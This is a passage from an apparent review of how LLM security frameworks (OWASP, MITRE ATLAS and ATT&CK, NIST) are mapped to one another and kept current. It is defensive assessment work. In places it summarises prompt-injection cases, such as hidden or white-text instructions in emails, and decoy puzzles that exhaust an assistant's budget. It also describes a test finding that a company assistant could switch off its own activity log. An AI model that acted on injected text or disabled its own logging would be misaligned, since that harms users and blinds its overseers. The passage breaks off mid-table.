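A simple program could have caught this by comparing each code and name with OWASP's published list. The Cloud Security Alliance calls invented categories and similar structural errors "invisible on spot-check and trivial to catch with automated rules". Even if the labels were corrected to match the codes, TheArtOfService would still have no link between prompt injection and injection.

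#### Why careful mappers can still differ

Some of Singh and colleagues' mappings are debatable too. CWE-79, cross-site scripting, occurs when a web page includes untrusted text that the browser runs as code. They place it under prompt injection, partly because a prompt injection can have the same effects. Another mapper could place it under improper output handling, since the browser runs the script only because the application failed to make the model's output safe. For the company assistant, the second mapping is more useful because it leads the developer to the fault that needs repair, which is in the chat window's code.

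The link to CWE-1427 is the strongest in that row. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the CWE entry, describes software that builds prompts from outside data such that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. It presents prompt injection as a fault in the product, in nearly the same terms as OWASP.

MITRE has a similar entry for output, *CWE-1426*, improper validation of generative AI output. Singh and colleagues do not list it under improper output handling, although the names are almost the same. They may have had a good reason, since MITRE discourages people from using CWE-1426 to label real vulnerabilities. But a mapper who took that advice to apply only to labelling vulnerabilities, and not to relating two lists, could reasonably include it.

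The embedding row links to CWE-203 and CWE-208, which describe attackers learning secrets from small differences in how a system responds. Such attacks do happen with retrieval indexes, but the row omits the most common problem, missing authorisation (CWE-862), which Singh and colleagues list only under excessive agency. Missing authorisation is the fault when, for example, a trainee's search at the engineering firm returns passages from board papers.

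The new edition of the OWASP list is another source of disagreement. It adds terminal control codes to improper output handling. These correspond to CWE-150, which someone mapping from the 2025 text had less reason to choose. If Appendix A and the paper differ on a weakness like this, the change of edition alone may explain the difference.

An assessor can measure agreement between two mappers by dividing the number of links both chose by the number that either chose. If one mapper links improper output handling to CWE-116 and CWE-502, and another links it to CWE-79, CWE-89 and CWE-116, they share one link out of four, or 25%. This may be too harsh, since CWE-79 often results from the faulty encoding that CWE-116 describes. Comparing broad categories instead can be far too generous, as Farinha found when random pairs of items agreed about 98% of the time. An assessor should therefore report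 the percentage together with the level of detail used and the result for randomly shuffled links.

The comparison is most useful for choosing what to review, since the percentage cannot prove the links right or show which mapper was wrong. For now, the engineering firm could accept the links the mappers agree on and spend its time on rows such as prompt injection and output handling.

### What a score of 62% counts

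The same page from TheArtOfService shows how little a single coverage figure can mean. Its header lists 11 controls mapped, 0 gaps and 62% coverage, but the text below lists direct mappings for 5 of 8 controls and 3 gaps.

The 62% figure is 5 divided by 8, rounded down. OWASP's list has ten entries, but TheArtOfService combines most of them into pairs, such as improper output handling with misinformation. The "11 controls mapped" are 11 links, since one group can have several. The same table supports several other scores.

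| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| TheArtOfService's groups with at least one link | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| OWASP LLM entries that belong to a linked group | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Web categories with at least one link | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Possible pairs of group and category that have a link | 11 of 80 (14%) |

All four counts are correct, but none measures how much of an entry's content the web list addresses. Combining entries also creates links that may be unintended. Misinformation appears to match broken access control, perhaps only because it shares a group with improper output handling. Singh and colleagues found no CWE equivalent for misinformation because it comes from how a model generates text rather than from a conventional code flaw.

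The "0 gaps" is probably an arithmetic error. TheArtOfService's *MITRE ATT&CK vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* has a similar conflict between its header, which lists 4 mapped controls and 4 gaps, and its text, which lists 1 mapped control out of 8 and 7 gaps. Both headers are consistent with a formula that subtracts the number of links from eight, instead of the number of linked controls. For ATT&CK this gives 8 − 4 = 4, and for the LLM list it gives 8 − 11 = −3, which the page might display as zero. If this is the formula, adding links to a single group would hide gaps elsewhere.

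The table has no link for data and model poisoning, and the text lists one of its three gaps under "Monitoring and Testing", which isn't an OWASP entry. A manager at the engineering firm who saw only the header could still conclude that the firm's web security programme left no gaps in its LLM security.

Further down the page, TheArtOfService explains that the 62% counts candidate mappings before any review. It also sells a reviewed crosswalk, built to order for $299. Although the company publishes the unreviewed 62% at the top of the page, it won't publish a coverage figure for the paid crosswalk until the review is complete, because "reporting an unreviewed number would be worse than reporting none."

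CIS Mapper, a gap-analysis tool, follows a similar practice but discloses more about it. It reports that reviewers have approved 46,557 of its 92,524 mappings, or 50.3%. The rate ranges from 72.5% for the CIS Controls, a widely used set of controls, to 37.1% for the lowest level of a US defence standard. Its coverage scores use all the mappings, including AI-generated ones awaiting review, because using only approved mappings would understate coverage of newer frameworks. The tool could show coverage calculated both ways. A firm with 80% coverage from all mappings and 45% from approved ones would then know that 35 percentage points of its score depended on mappings nobody had checked.

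Even an approved link doesn't show what the mapper considered and rejected. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, records this in its mapping of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Where the mappers found no suitable control for one of NIST's suggested actions, they marked the row "no relationship" and noted that the comparison was functional. One such row covers an action on deciding how risky a generative AI system is. The action's factors include whether the system introduces significant new security vulnerabilities, so another mapper might well have found a related control. With the row included, that mapper can see the original judgment and challenge it.

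## What happened to mappings when the frameworks changed in 2026

A link between two frameworks can become wrong when either one changes, even if a named reviewer has approved it. In 2026 OWASP reordered its LLM list, MITRE split one of ATT&CK's tactics in two, and NIST drafted a replacement for its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Anyone using an older crosswalk has to work out which links these changes affected.

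### The new OWASP numbers

Eight of the ten entries have a new number in the 2026 edition.

| Entry (2026 name) | 2025 code | 2026 code | Change in rank | What the 2025 code means in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | None | Prompt injection |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | None | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Down 1 | Excessive agency |
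| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Down 1 | Supply chain |
| Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Down 5 | Data and model poisoning |
| Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Up 3 | Unbounded consumption |
| Hidden context exposure (was system prompt leakage) | LLM07 | LLM08 | Down 1 | Misinformation |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Down 1 | Hidden context exposure |
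| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | Up 2 | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Up 4 | Improper output handling |

Unbounded consumption rose four places, the largest rise on the list, and improper output handling fell five, the largest move in either direction. The newsletter writer whyaiman calls excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest move in *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, but reports unbounded consumption's four-place rise in the next paragraph.

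All ten codes exist in both editions, so a program that checks for broken links would not flag an outdated crosswalk. If the engineering firm's 2025 crosswalk links LLM06 to the least-privilege control AC-6, a developer who reads it alongside the 2026 list could conclude that AC-6 limits the assistant's spending.

Software can fully repair renumbered codes if it knows which edition each code came from, but it has to change them all at once. If a developer runs eight find-and-replace commands in numerical order, the first turns LLM03 into LLM04, and the second turns every LLM04 into LLM05, including those the first just created. By the end, supply chain, poisoning, improper output handling and unbounded consumption all have the code LLM06, and hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses and misinformation all have LLM07.

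Running a correct conversion twice also produces wrong codes. The first run changes excessive agency from LLM06 to LLM03, and the second changes it to LLM04. Including the year in every code prevents both mistakes, because a program searching for LLM04:2025 will ignore LLM04:2026.

### A new name with a wider scope

When OWASP renamed system prompt leakage, it also extended the entry to tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. Software can replace the name but can't determine whether the old links still address the whole entry. For example, if the firm had linked system prompt leakage to a rule against putting passwords in the system prompt, that rule wouldn't cover a password in a tool description, which now falls under the same entry.

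A leak that testers found under the narrower entry still belongs under the wider one. But a test that found nothing covers only the system prompt, so somebody has to test the rest of what the wider entry covers.

A wider scope is also easy to misread. CyberSaint describes hidden context exposure as "covering fine-tuning subversion". Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a task, so tampering with it fits data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) much better. A mapper who relied on this summary would probably make an incorrect mapping.

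### The same name with different content

Prompt injection (LLM01) kept its number and name, but the entry now also covers images, audio and video. A crosswalk that links LLM01 to a text filter looks as valid as it did in 2025, even though the filter cannot detect an instruction in a photograph.

Software can compare the two editions and flag every changed passage, but a person has to decide whether the change affects a link. ATT&CK makes this easier because each item has its own version number. In the April 2026 release, MITRE moved ten data components for company networks from version 2.0 to 3.0. A data component is a kind of evidence that defenders can collect, such as the creation of a file. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes the old and new values of each field. Its comparison shows that the component for scheduled jobs now also applies to mobile devices.

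MITRE does not change an item's version number for what it calls patches, which correct things like typos, web addresses and metadata.

### One tactic becomes two

Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to PT Security's *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers attackers who blend into normal activity, while security tools keep running but fail to detect them. Defense Impairment covers attackers who interfere with the defences themselves, for example by switching them off or deleting logs.

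The security software company D3 Security points out that Stealth inherited Defense Evasion's code, TA0005. Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. Detection rules that cite TA0005 therefore still work, but Hive Security (2026) warns that they now describe a narrower set of behaviour. Suppose the engineering firm has ten rules labelled TA0005, seven that look for hidden activity and three that look for tampering with logs. After the update, its dashboard could show ten rules for Stealth and none for Defense Impairment.

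Software can use MITRE's crosswalk from the old arrangement to the new one to move a rule automatically, but only if the rule's technique has a single new place. The split depends on the attacker's intent, and PT Security notes that some techniques appear under both tactics. Someone therefore has to read the rules for those techniques, as well as any rule labelled only with the old tactic. D3 Security suggests testing at the same time whether the rules detect attacks, since the release did not change how attackers behave.

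MITRE also retired the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and rearranged its sub-techniques. Hive Security's article, written two days before the release, uses the same name for the new tactic, so a mapper working from the article could easily confuse the tactic with the retired technique.

Mappings between ATLAS and ATT&CK also need review, because ATLAS took most of its tactics from ATT&CK. In February, MITRE classified OpenClaw's configuration changes as Defense Evasion in ATLAS, and a mapper could have paired that tactic with the ATT&CK tactic of the same name. Now that ATT&CK has split its tactic, switching off user confirmation fits Defense Impairment best, while hiding an instruction in white text is closer to Stealth.

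#### Replaced and abandoned items

In its release notes, MITRE calls an item "revoked" if another item replaces it and "deprecated" if none does. Revoked items are easier for software to handle. In version 19, MITRE revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems and named one successor for each. For example, System Firmware became a sub-technique of Modify Firmware.

When a framework deprecates an entry, the mapper has to find another match or record a gap. Archiving the old links is safer than deleting them, because a removed entry can return. In October 2026, MITRE brought back a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, nine major versions earlier.

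#### Which relationships survive

NIST's set-theory labels help show which links need rechecking. In the table, a framework item widens if it keeps all its old content and gains more, as hidden context exposure did, and narrows if it only loses content, as TA0005 did.

| Relationship of a control or test to the old item | After the item widens | After the item narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Becomes a subset | Becomes a superset |
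| Subset | Still a subset | Check again |
| Superset | They still overlap, but check how far | Still a superset |
| Intersects | They still overlap, but check how far | Check again |
| No relationship | Check again | Still no relationship |

A concept crosswalk contains none of these labels, so its users have to recheck every link to an item that changed.

### How often the frameworks change

| Framework | Release rhythm | Recent editions |
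|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly | May and July 2026, among others |
| MITRE ATT&CK | About twice a year | October 2025, April 2026, October 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Irregular | 2023, November 2024, August 2026 |
| NIST AI RMF | No fixed schedule | January 2023 |

Cunningham and Dotter explain that MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases to deliver updates faster. A firm that reviews its crosswalk once a year would skip eleven of every twelve releases. ATT&CK is easier to plan for because its major releases arrive each April and October. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the minor releases in between correct typos and data and typically add no new content.

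New techniques leave existing links intact but lower coverage figures. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 in November. If a red team had tests for 60 of the original 66, its coverage would have fallen from 91% to 71% in those two months with no change to its tests. A manager who saw only the percentages might think the team's work had got worse.

### NIST's new taxonomy of attacks

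NIST has published its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning under three series numbers. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft, numbered IR 8269. NIST replaced it with AI 100-2, published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025. The next edition, the November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-102, so anyone watching only for a new version of AI 100-2 could have missed it.

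NIST added an index of attacks and mitigations in the 2025 edition. The draft has a second, separate index for attacks on agents, according to NIST's announcement. Anyone who mapped the firm's hidden email to the 2025 index now has to check both indexes, because the attack combines an indirect prompt injection with the misuse of an agent's mail tool. Links to the draft should be provisional until NIST publishes the final text.

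The draft also uses the new federal term, "SI systems", although Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old one. Because of the new term, a program that compares the 2025 and 2026 editions word by word would flag many passages whose meaning hasn't changed. The mapper could avoid most of these false alarms by changing "SI" back to "AI" in a working copy first.

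### Version pinning and its cost

Version pinning means recording which edition of each framework a mapping applies to. For example, a mapping that identifies excessive agency as "LLM06:2025" will stay correct, even though "LLM06" without a year stopped referring to that risk in August 2026.

A year or publication date is sometimes too vague to pin a mapping to one version of a framework. OWASP dates its release page for the 2026 LLM list 3 August, while the software company Superblocks gives the date as 4 August. The Agentic Top 10 is also labelled 2026, but OWASP published it in December 2025, when the LLM list still used its 2025 codes. A mapping between "the two OWASP lists" made in early 2026 would therefore use those older codes.

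Even a single edition can have more than one version. NIST uploaded a corrected PDF of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) in April 2025, and in June it noted another error to fix later. An assessor who needs an exact record can save the file or note its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the file does.

Pinning a mapping to one edition of a framework keeps it accurate but not current. TheArtOfService's crosswalk to OWASP's web list includes the 2025 edition of the LLM list in its title, which is good practice. But someone who looks up poisoning by its 2026 code, LLM05, will find links to access control and outdated components. Those links belong to improper output handling, which was LLM05 in the 2025 edition. The crosswalk has no link for poisoning, and a reader using the 2026 codes could miss that gap.

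Keeping old pins also takes work. The firm has to store old editions, convert codes when it compares results from different years, and decide when a mapping is too old to use. Its software may not support the older edition. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* says that users creating or editing a custom rule in Elastic's product can choose only version 19 tactics and techniques. A firm that wants to keep its version 18 labels needs to record them separately.

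For most firms, a reasonable compromise is to pin every mapping to a framework edition and update only the mappings in current use. Reports from finished assessments can keep their original codes, as long as the edition is clear.

### Updating an old finding

Suppose that in March 2026 the engineering firm's testers found that the company assistant could switch off its own activity log, a permission it didn't need. They recorded this under "LLM06, TA0005, Measure 2.7" without naming any editions. In December, a new assessor wants to include the finding in a current report.

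The assessor can identify the editions from the finding's date. In March, the latest editions were the 2025 OWASP list, ATT&CK version 18.1 and AI RMF version 1.0. If the finding were from September, the assessor would have to read the description to learn which OWASP edition the testers used.

| March 2026 label | Edition | December 2026 label | How the assessor updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM06, excessive agency | 2025 | LLM03:2026, excessive agency | Looks up the new number and checks the new text |
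| TA0005, Defense Evasion | v18.1 | TA0112, Defense Impairment (v20) | Reads the finding, which is about disabling a log and not about hiding |
| Measure 2.7, security and resilience | 1.0 | Measure 2.7 (version 1.0) | Adds the version number |

A program that converted only the OWASP codes would have left TA0005 in place and filed the finding under Stealth. The assessor keeps the old labels beside the new ones so anyone with the March report can match the two records. The testers have to repeat the test before the firm reports the weakness as current, because the developers may have changed the assistant's permissions since March.

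## Three studies that lay several frameworks over one system

The finding about the assistant's activity log now has three labels, linked only because they all apply to that finding. Three papers from 2026 link whole frameworks by comparing each one with a shared reference outside the frameworks. *From Models to Services* uses security goals as the reference. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the stages of a model's life, and Huang and colleagues use rules that a computer can evaluate. The choice of reference largely determines which gaps each comparison can reveal.

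### Security goals for a rented model

*From Models to Services* examines which risks of a rented model the frameworks and the research literature address. It defines six goals and rates seven groups of frameworks and regulations against them. It counts a goal as covered if a framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the framework addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category.

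The table gives the ratings for four groups. The other three are the Cloud Security Alliance's guides to LLM threats, ISO/IEC 42001 and China's rules on generative AI.

| Goal | Requirement | OWASP list (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Outsiders cannot learn the model's weights or the system prompt | Covers | Covers | Partly | Partly |
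| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, answers and training data stay private | Covers | Covers | Covers | Partly |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its provider's policy and ranks the developer's instructions above the user's | Covers | Covers | Covers | Partly |
| Service integrity | The customer gets the model and the bill that the contract promises | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
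| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and affordable under attack | Covers | Covers | Does not cover | Does not cover |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and audit behaviour | Does not cover | Does not cover | Covers | Covers |

The paper appeared in November 2026 but uses the 2025 OWASP list. Its ratings would probably be the same under the new edition because all ten risks are still on the list.

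One concrete threat can be enough for a framework to count as covering a goal. For example, ATLAS covers availability and cost through its techniques for denial of service and cost harvesting. A rating therefore doesn't show how much of a goal's content the framework addresses, which the coverage formula would measure.

#### Getting the model that the customer paid for

Service integrity is the least familiar of the six goals. The paper defines it with two conditions, which must hold for every request *x*:

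D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) is the range of outputs the service produces and M\*(x) is the range the contracted model would produce. D measures the difference between them, and ε allows for harmless variation between machines. In the second, the bill c must equal the published price π for the τ tokens the service actually used. Tokens are the fragments of text a model processes and a provider charges for.

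Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and a request needs 2,000, so the bill should be 2 cents. A provider that reports 3,000 tokens and charges 3 cents breaks the second condition. It could also make the model generate 1,000 pointless tokens of hidden reasoning. The bill would then match the tokens used, but the output would no longer match the contracted model's, which breaks the first condition. The customer would see the same answer and the same 3-cent bill in both cases. (The goal also requires that files loaded with the model run no undeclared code.)

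Every framework in the table covers this goal only partly, through categories for tampered models and other supply chain problems. None requires a provider to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used.

The paper cites a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues of nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. Customers there were not getting quite the model they were sold, though this doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider might have compressed the model to run it more cheaply. The test needs a reference copy of the model, which the engineering firm doesn't have because it rents a closed one. The firm could only compare current outputs with earlier ones, and it couldn't check the bill at all.

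#### Agreement without protection

The researchers also searched the literature up to June 2026, narrowed 2,316 records to 91 studies, and added 29 through citations and targeted searches. Of these 120 studies, 50 propose defences. For each defence, the researchers recorded its goal, the attacker it targets, who can deploy it, and whether anyone had tested it on a commercial service or against attacks adapted to it. A second researcher independently coded 30 of the studies. Agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

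Behavioural integrity appears in 44.2% of the studies. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together appear in only 13.3%. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse as a risk, yet none of the 50 defences addresses it. All four frameworks in the table also have a category for tampered components, but none of the defences targets the supply chain attackers who tamper with them.

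Finding the same risk in three frameworks tells an assessor that three groups recognised it. The groups may have read the same research, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than it looks, and it doesn't show that anybody can stop the attack. Even a published defence may not help much. The paper reports that Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the defences they tested against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most. The original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero.

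But developers have limited usage for decades without writing papers about it, so a gap in the research is not necessarily a gap in practice. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a token cap, a rate limit and a list of permitted models together removed all ten findings of unbounded consumption, while a defence that only refused requests removed none.

Such limits solve only part of the problem. *From Models to Services* describes an attack in which someone hides a decoy puzzle in material that the model will retrieve. The model still gives its usual answer, but on one benchmark it took up to 46 times as long. An email containing such a puzzle could make the company assistant use up its daily allowance by mid-morning. The cap would protect the firm's budget, but the staff would have no assistant until the next day.

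The researchers included only a representative sample of work on behavioural integrity, so 44.2% probably understates its share. They also treat their counts for availability and cost as lower bounds. The kappa figures measure agreement on the coding of studies, not on the ratings of frameworks. Another reader might well draw the line between "covers" and "partly" differently in those ratings.

### Lifecycle stages

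Batzolis and colleagues ask when in a model's life each governance requirement applies. They find that the three main governance texts are organized differently. NIST groups its outcomes by function, the EU AI Act assigns duties by a system's risk and a company's role, and ISO/IEC 42001 follows a management cycle.

Suppose the engineering firm restricts its assistant's mail tool. In the NIST framework, this is a risk response under the Manage function. Under the Act, the firm must first determine whether the assistant is high-risk and whether the firm counts as its provider. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the restriction is a control that the firm selects, applies and later reviews. None of the three specifies when in development the firm should restrict the tool.

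*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which reconciles the same three texts, nevertheless calls the NIST framework "lifecycle-based". The two descriptions are compatible, because NIST expects organisations to manage risk throughout a system's life but doesn't tie the framework's outcomes to particular stages.

Batzolis and colleagues divide the life cycle of an LLM system into 32 stages in four layers: Data (6 stages), Model (9), Distribution (5) and Application (12). They start a new stage wherever there is a significant change in who could attack, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. For example, they separate supervised fine-tuning from alignment because different people could tamper with each, though developers often treat the two as one step. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on sample answers, which the people who prepare them could poison, while alignment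 trains it on human rankings of answers, which the people who rank them could corrupt.

#### Following Article 10 to its stage

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, covering its origin, labelling and possible bias. Batzolis and colleagues assign each provision to the point where the regulated activity takes place, so they put most of Article 10 in the Data layer, in the same row as NIST's Map 1 and Map 4 and the ISO controls on data resources. They put Article 10's requirements on bias and representativeness under ethics, which applies to every layer.

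Their published table gives only the article's layer. The article appears to fit the descriptions of at least three stages, namely data sourcing (1.1), annotation (1.4), and provenance and integrity (1.6), so a single legal duty may need three teams.

This analysis is most useful at the boundary between the Data and Model layers, where the data team hands over records of origin, consent and bias for the model team to rely on. Nobody outside the organisation checks that the records are complete before training starts, and later tests can't fully make up for missing ones. If the engineering firm extended its assistant to rank job applicants, this handover would have taken place inside the model supplier's company, probably long before the firm signed its contract.

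#### Decisions early, evidence late

Batzolis and colleagues also divided the provisions into those that shape decisions, such as which data to use, and those that produce evidence, such as logs and reports. In the Data and Model layers, 10 of 11 provisions shape decisions. All 22 provisions from the boundary between Model and Distribution onwards produce evidence. An organisation could therefore meet every later requirement while relying on early decisions that nobody had verified.

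The general pattern is plausible, but the numbers make the division look cleaner than it is. The paper describes the Act's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing, yet its table puts two of them, the summary of training data and adversarial testing, in the first two layers, so at most 9 of 11 shape decisions. Article 10 is also hard to classify, because it affects which data a company may use and requires records of that choice.

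The paper's claim that the first two layers lack enforcement is also too strong. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider that breaks Article 10 can face the same fines as one that breaks Article 15, although regulators may find an early violation harder to detect.

Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages. They illustrate the model with three known kinds of attack but do not test whether it helps anyone find a flaw. The model is also large, giving users 53 places to ask questions across its 32 stages, 12 operational functions and nine governance categories. Batzolis and colleagues suggest starting with only the four layers and the three handovers between them.

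### Executable rules

Huang and colleagues ask whether an assessment can give the same result every time for the same evidence. They score controls from a project's files instead of attacking it. Their scheme has 62 controls, but they tested only the 15 that can be checked in a public code repository, using five open-source projects. The rules cover 54 techniques from ATLAS version 5.1.1 (November 2025).

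The scores, from 0 to 3, follow a written scale. For rate limits, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to usage. A control scores 0 if the files contain no evidence of it.

The program then calculates the strength of each ATLAS mitigation from two groups of controls. Mandatory controls are all necessary, while any one of the alternative controls will do:

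strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

Finally, the program works out how feasible each technique remains. Some mitigations are core, meaning nothing else can replace them, and others are optional. The program checks the conditions in this table from top to bottom and stops at the first one that holds.

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | A core mitigation has strength 0 |
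| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one has at least 2 |

#### A worked example

Huang and colleagues suggest access control and rate limits as core protections against an attacker who copies a model by querying it repeatedly, with monitoring as optional. The table applies the rules to their scores for two of the projects, KServe and vLLM, which developers use to run models on servers. For simplicity, it treats each control as the only evidence for one mitigation.

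| Project and assessor | Access control (core) | Rate limit (core) | Abuse detection (optional) | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe, first assessor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| KServe, second assessor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| vLLM, both assessors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two assessors scored the same version of KServe using only the same listed files, but they disagreed by one point on each control, which moved the result from 2 to the maximum of 3. Across both projects, they gave identical scores for 18 of 30 controls (60%) and came within one point on 11 of the other 12. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That may be true of totals over 54 techniques, but small differences matter more for a single technique, where the difference between 0 and 1 on a core control decides whether the program reports the worst result.

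They also added two safeguards to copies of KServe and vLLM: an automatically generated list of software components and a code scanner that runs with each change. In each project, one technique out of 54 dropped from feasibility 1 to 0. KServe still had 19 techniques at level 3 because the new safeguards did not provide the core protections it lacked. This result is sensible, and it would be informative for a manager who expected two new tools to change the score substantially.

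#### What the proof covers

Huang and colleagues formally verified four properties of the rules. Results stay between 0 and 3, every set of scores produces a result, the program respects the order of the conditions, and a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. They turned these properties into 302 checks. For each one, a solver searched all permitted scores for a counterexample and found none.

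This is useful because a rule that penalized a firm for improving its access control would be hard to notice by trying a few examples. But all 302 checks concern the program's logic, and none tests whether an attacker could carry out a technique that the program classifies as infeasible.

The researchers' comparison of policies shows that repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. They multiply each technique's feasibility by its impact, which is fixed at 2, and add up the results. Under their normal rules, KServe scores 198. If alternative controls can no longer substitute for one another, KServe and the other four projects all score 324, the maximum. Even raising eight controls to full strength did not change the score under these strict rules, so it was no longer useful. If any one control can replace all the others, KServe scores 192. Each of these scores is perfectly repeatable, but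 the method provides no way to tell which is right.

Checking whether the scores are accurate would require comparing them with the results of attacks. A red team could try techniques from each feasibility level on the same projects without knowing the scores. If techniques at level 3 succeeded no more often than those at level 0, the scores would be consistent but wrong. The scores are also open to doubt because the 15 controls in the experiment leave out the full scheme's control for filtering prompt injection. Controls documented outside the repository count as missing too, so a project may look weaker than it is.

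Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, take almost the opposite approach to scoring. They combine likelihood and impact with adjustments for governance, context and technical exposure, then run simulations to show how much the score might vary. This represents uncertainty more faithfully, but it gives an auditor many more judgements to dispute. Combining so many frameworks also makes it easy to misdescribe one. Muhammad and colleagues correctly list the NIST framework's four functions in one passage, but elsewhere they describe five, including "Monitor" and "Document" and leaving out Govern.

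### Choosing between goals, stages and rules

The table shows where the hidden email appears in each scheme.

| Common ground | The hidden email | Most useful for | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | A breach of behavioural integrity and data confidentiality | Finding risks that frameworks or researchers neglect | The order of the attack and who should act |
| Stages | A problem for retrieval, input validation and permission control, all in the Application layer | Dividing work between teams and checking what they hand over | Whether a control works |
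| Rules | A feasibility level for indirect prompt injection | Tracking whether recorded controls improve | Weaknesses that leave no trace in the files |

Goals are the easiest to maintain. The goal of keeping data private didn't change when OWASP renumbered its list, whereas someone has to recompile and recheck the rules for each ATLAS release they adopt. Someone can also add the order of an attack to the goals. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts from attacker goals such as stealing health records, then draws trees of the steps leading to each goal and the defences against those steps.

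Stages suit an organisation with several teams. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also uses stages, because data engineers, application developers and compliance officers each control different safeguards. The engineering firm rents its model, so it would mainly use the Application layer. Rules make most sense for a firm that repeatedly assesses similar systems, because they take a lot of work to write and maintain.

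Each paper's list of attackers matters as much as its common ground. *From Models to Services* treats the provider as a possible attacker, which reveals the gap in service integrity. The lifecycle model's four classes of attacker don't include a provider that cheats its customers, so sorting provisions by stage would be unlikely to reveal that gap. Huang and colleagues consider a supply chain attacker, an attacker who queries the model's interface, and an insider with access to data. None of these is the stranger who emails the engineering firm, so an assessor could follow their method perfectly without considering what such an email can do.

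### Whether more frameworks find more flaws

A sceptical developer at the engineering firm could object that all this is paperwork. The OWASP list, ATLAS and the NIST framework together contain more than 180 entries, techniques and outcomes. Working through them at ten minutes each would take over 30 hours, which a tester could use to attack the assistant instead.

The objection is older than LLMs. *COMMAND* (2022) argues that the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, encourages compliance and paperwork that probably divert resources from real improvements. *sec-certs* (2023) notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that some studies find compliance regimes can unintentionally encourage checklist-driven security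 work. These criticisms mostly concern certification, but they also apply to a firm that fills in a crosswalk without testing anything.

In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), workshop participants said certification was disproportionately expensive for small and medium-sized Danish companies. They still valued following a standard, with or without certification, because it gave them a foundation for their own security and helped them talk to clients.

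A second framework can reveal something about a flaw that the first leaves out. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mention LLM components. Most had CWE labels for familiar coding errors, such as running untrusted input as a command. The researchers then labeled 100 of the advisories using the 2025 OWASP list. The supply chain label applied to 44%, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%, and 37% needed more than one label.

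In one advisory, an attacker could run code through a template for building prompts. The CWE label correctly describes the coding error but doesn't show that the attack goes through prompts and text the model generates. A developer with only that label might fix one template and leave the same route open elsewhere. The high figure for supply chain is less informative because every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other people install.

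This answers only part of the sceptical developer's objection. Shifat and colleagues show that two frameworks describe known flaws better than one, but not whether using both helps anyone find new flaws.

The closest measurement is in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, where Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared two tools that predict threats from a system's design. Microsoft's tool uses STRIDE, a list of six general kinds of threat. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses an LLM with seven frameworks, including STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list. They ran both tools on two applications whose deliberate flaws served as a list of correct answers.

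| Flaws covered | ThreMoLIA (seven frameworks) | Microsoft's tool (STRIDE) |
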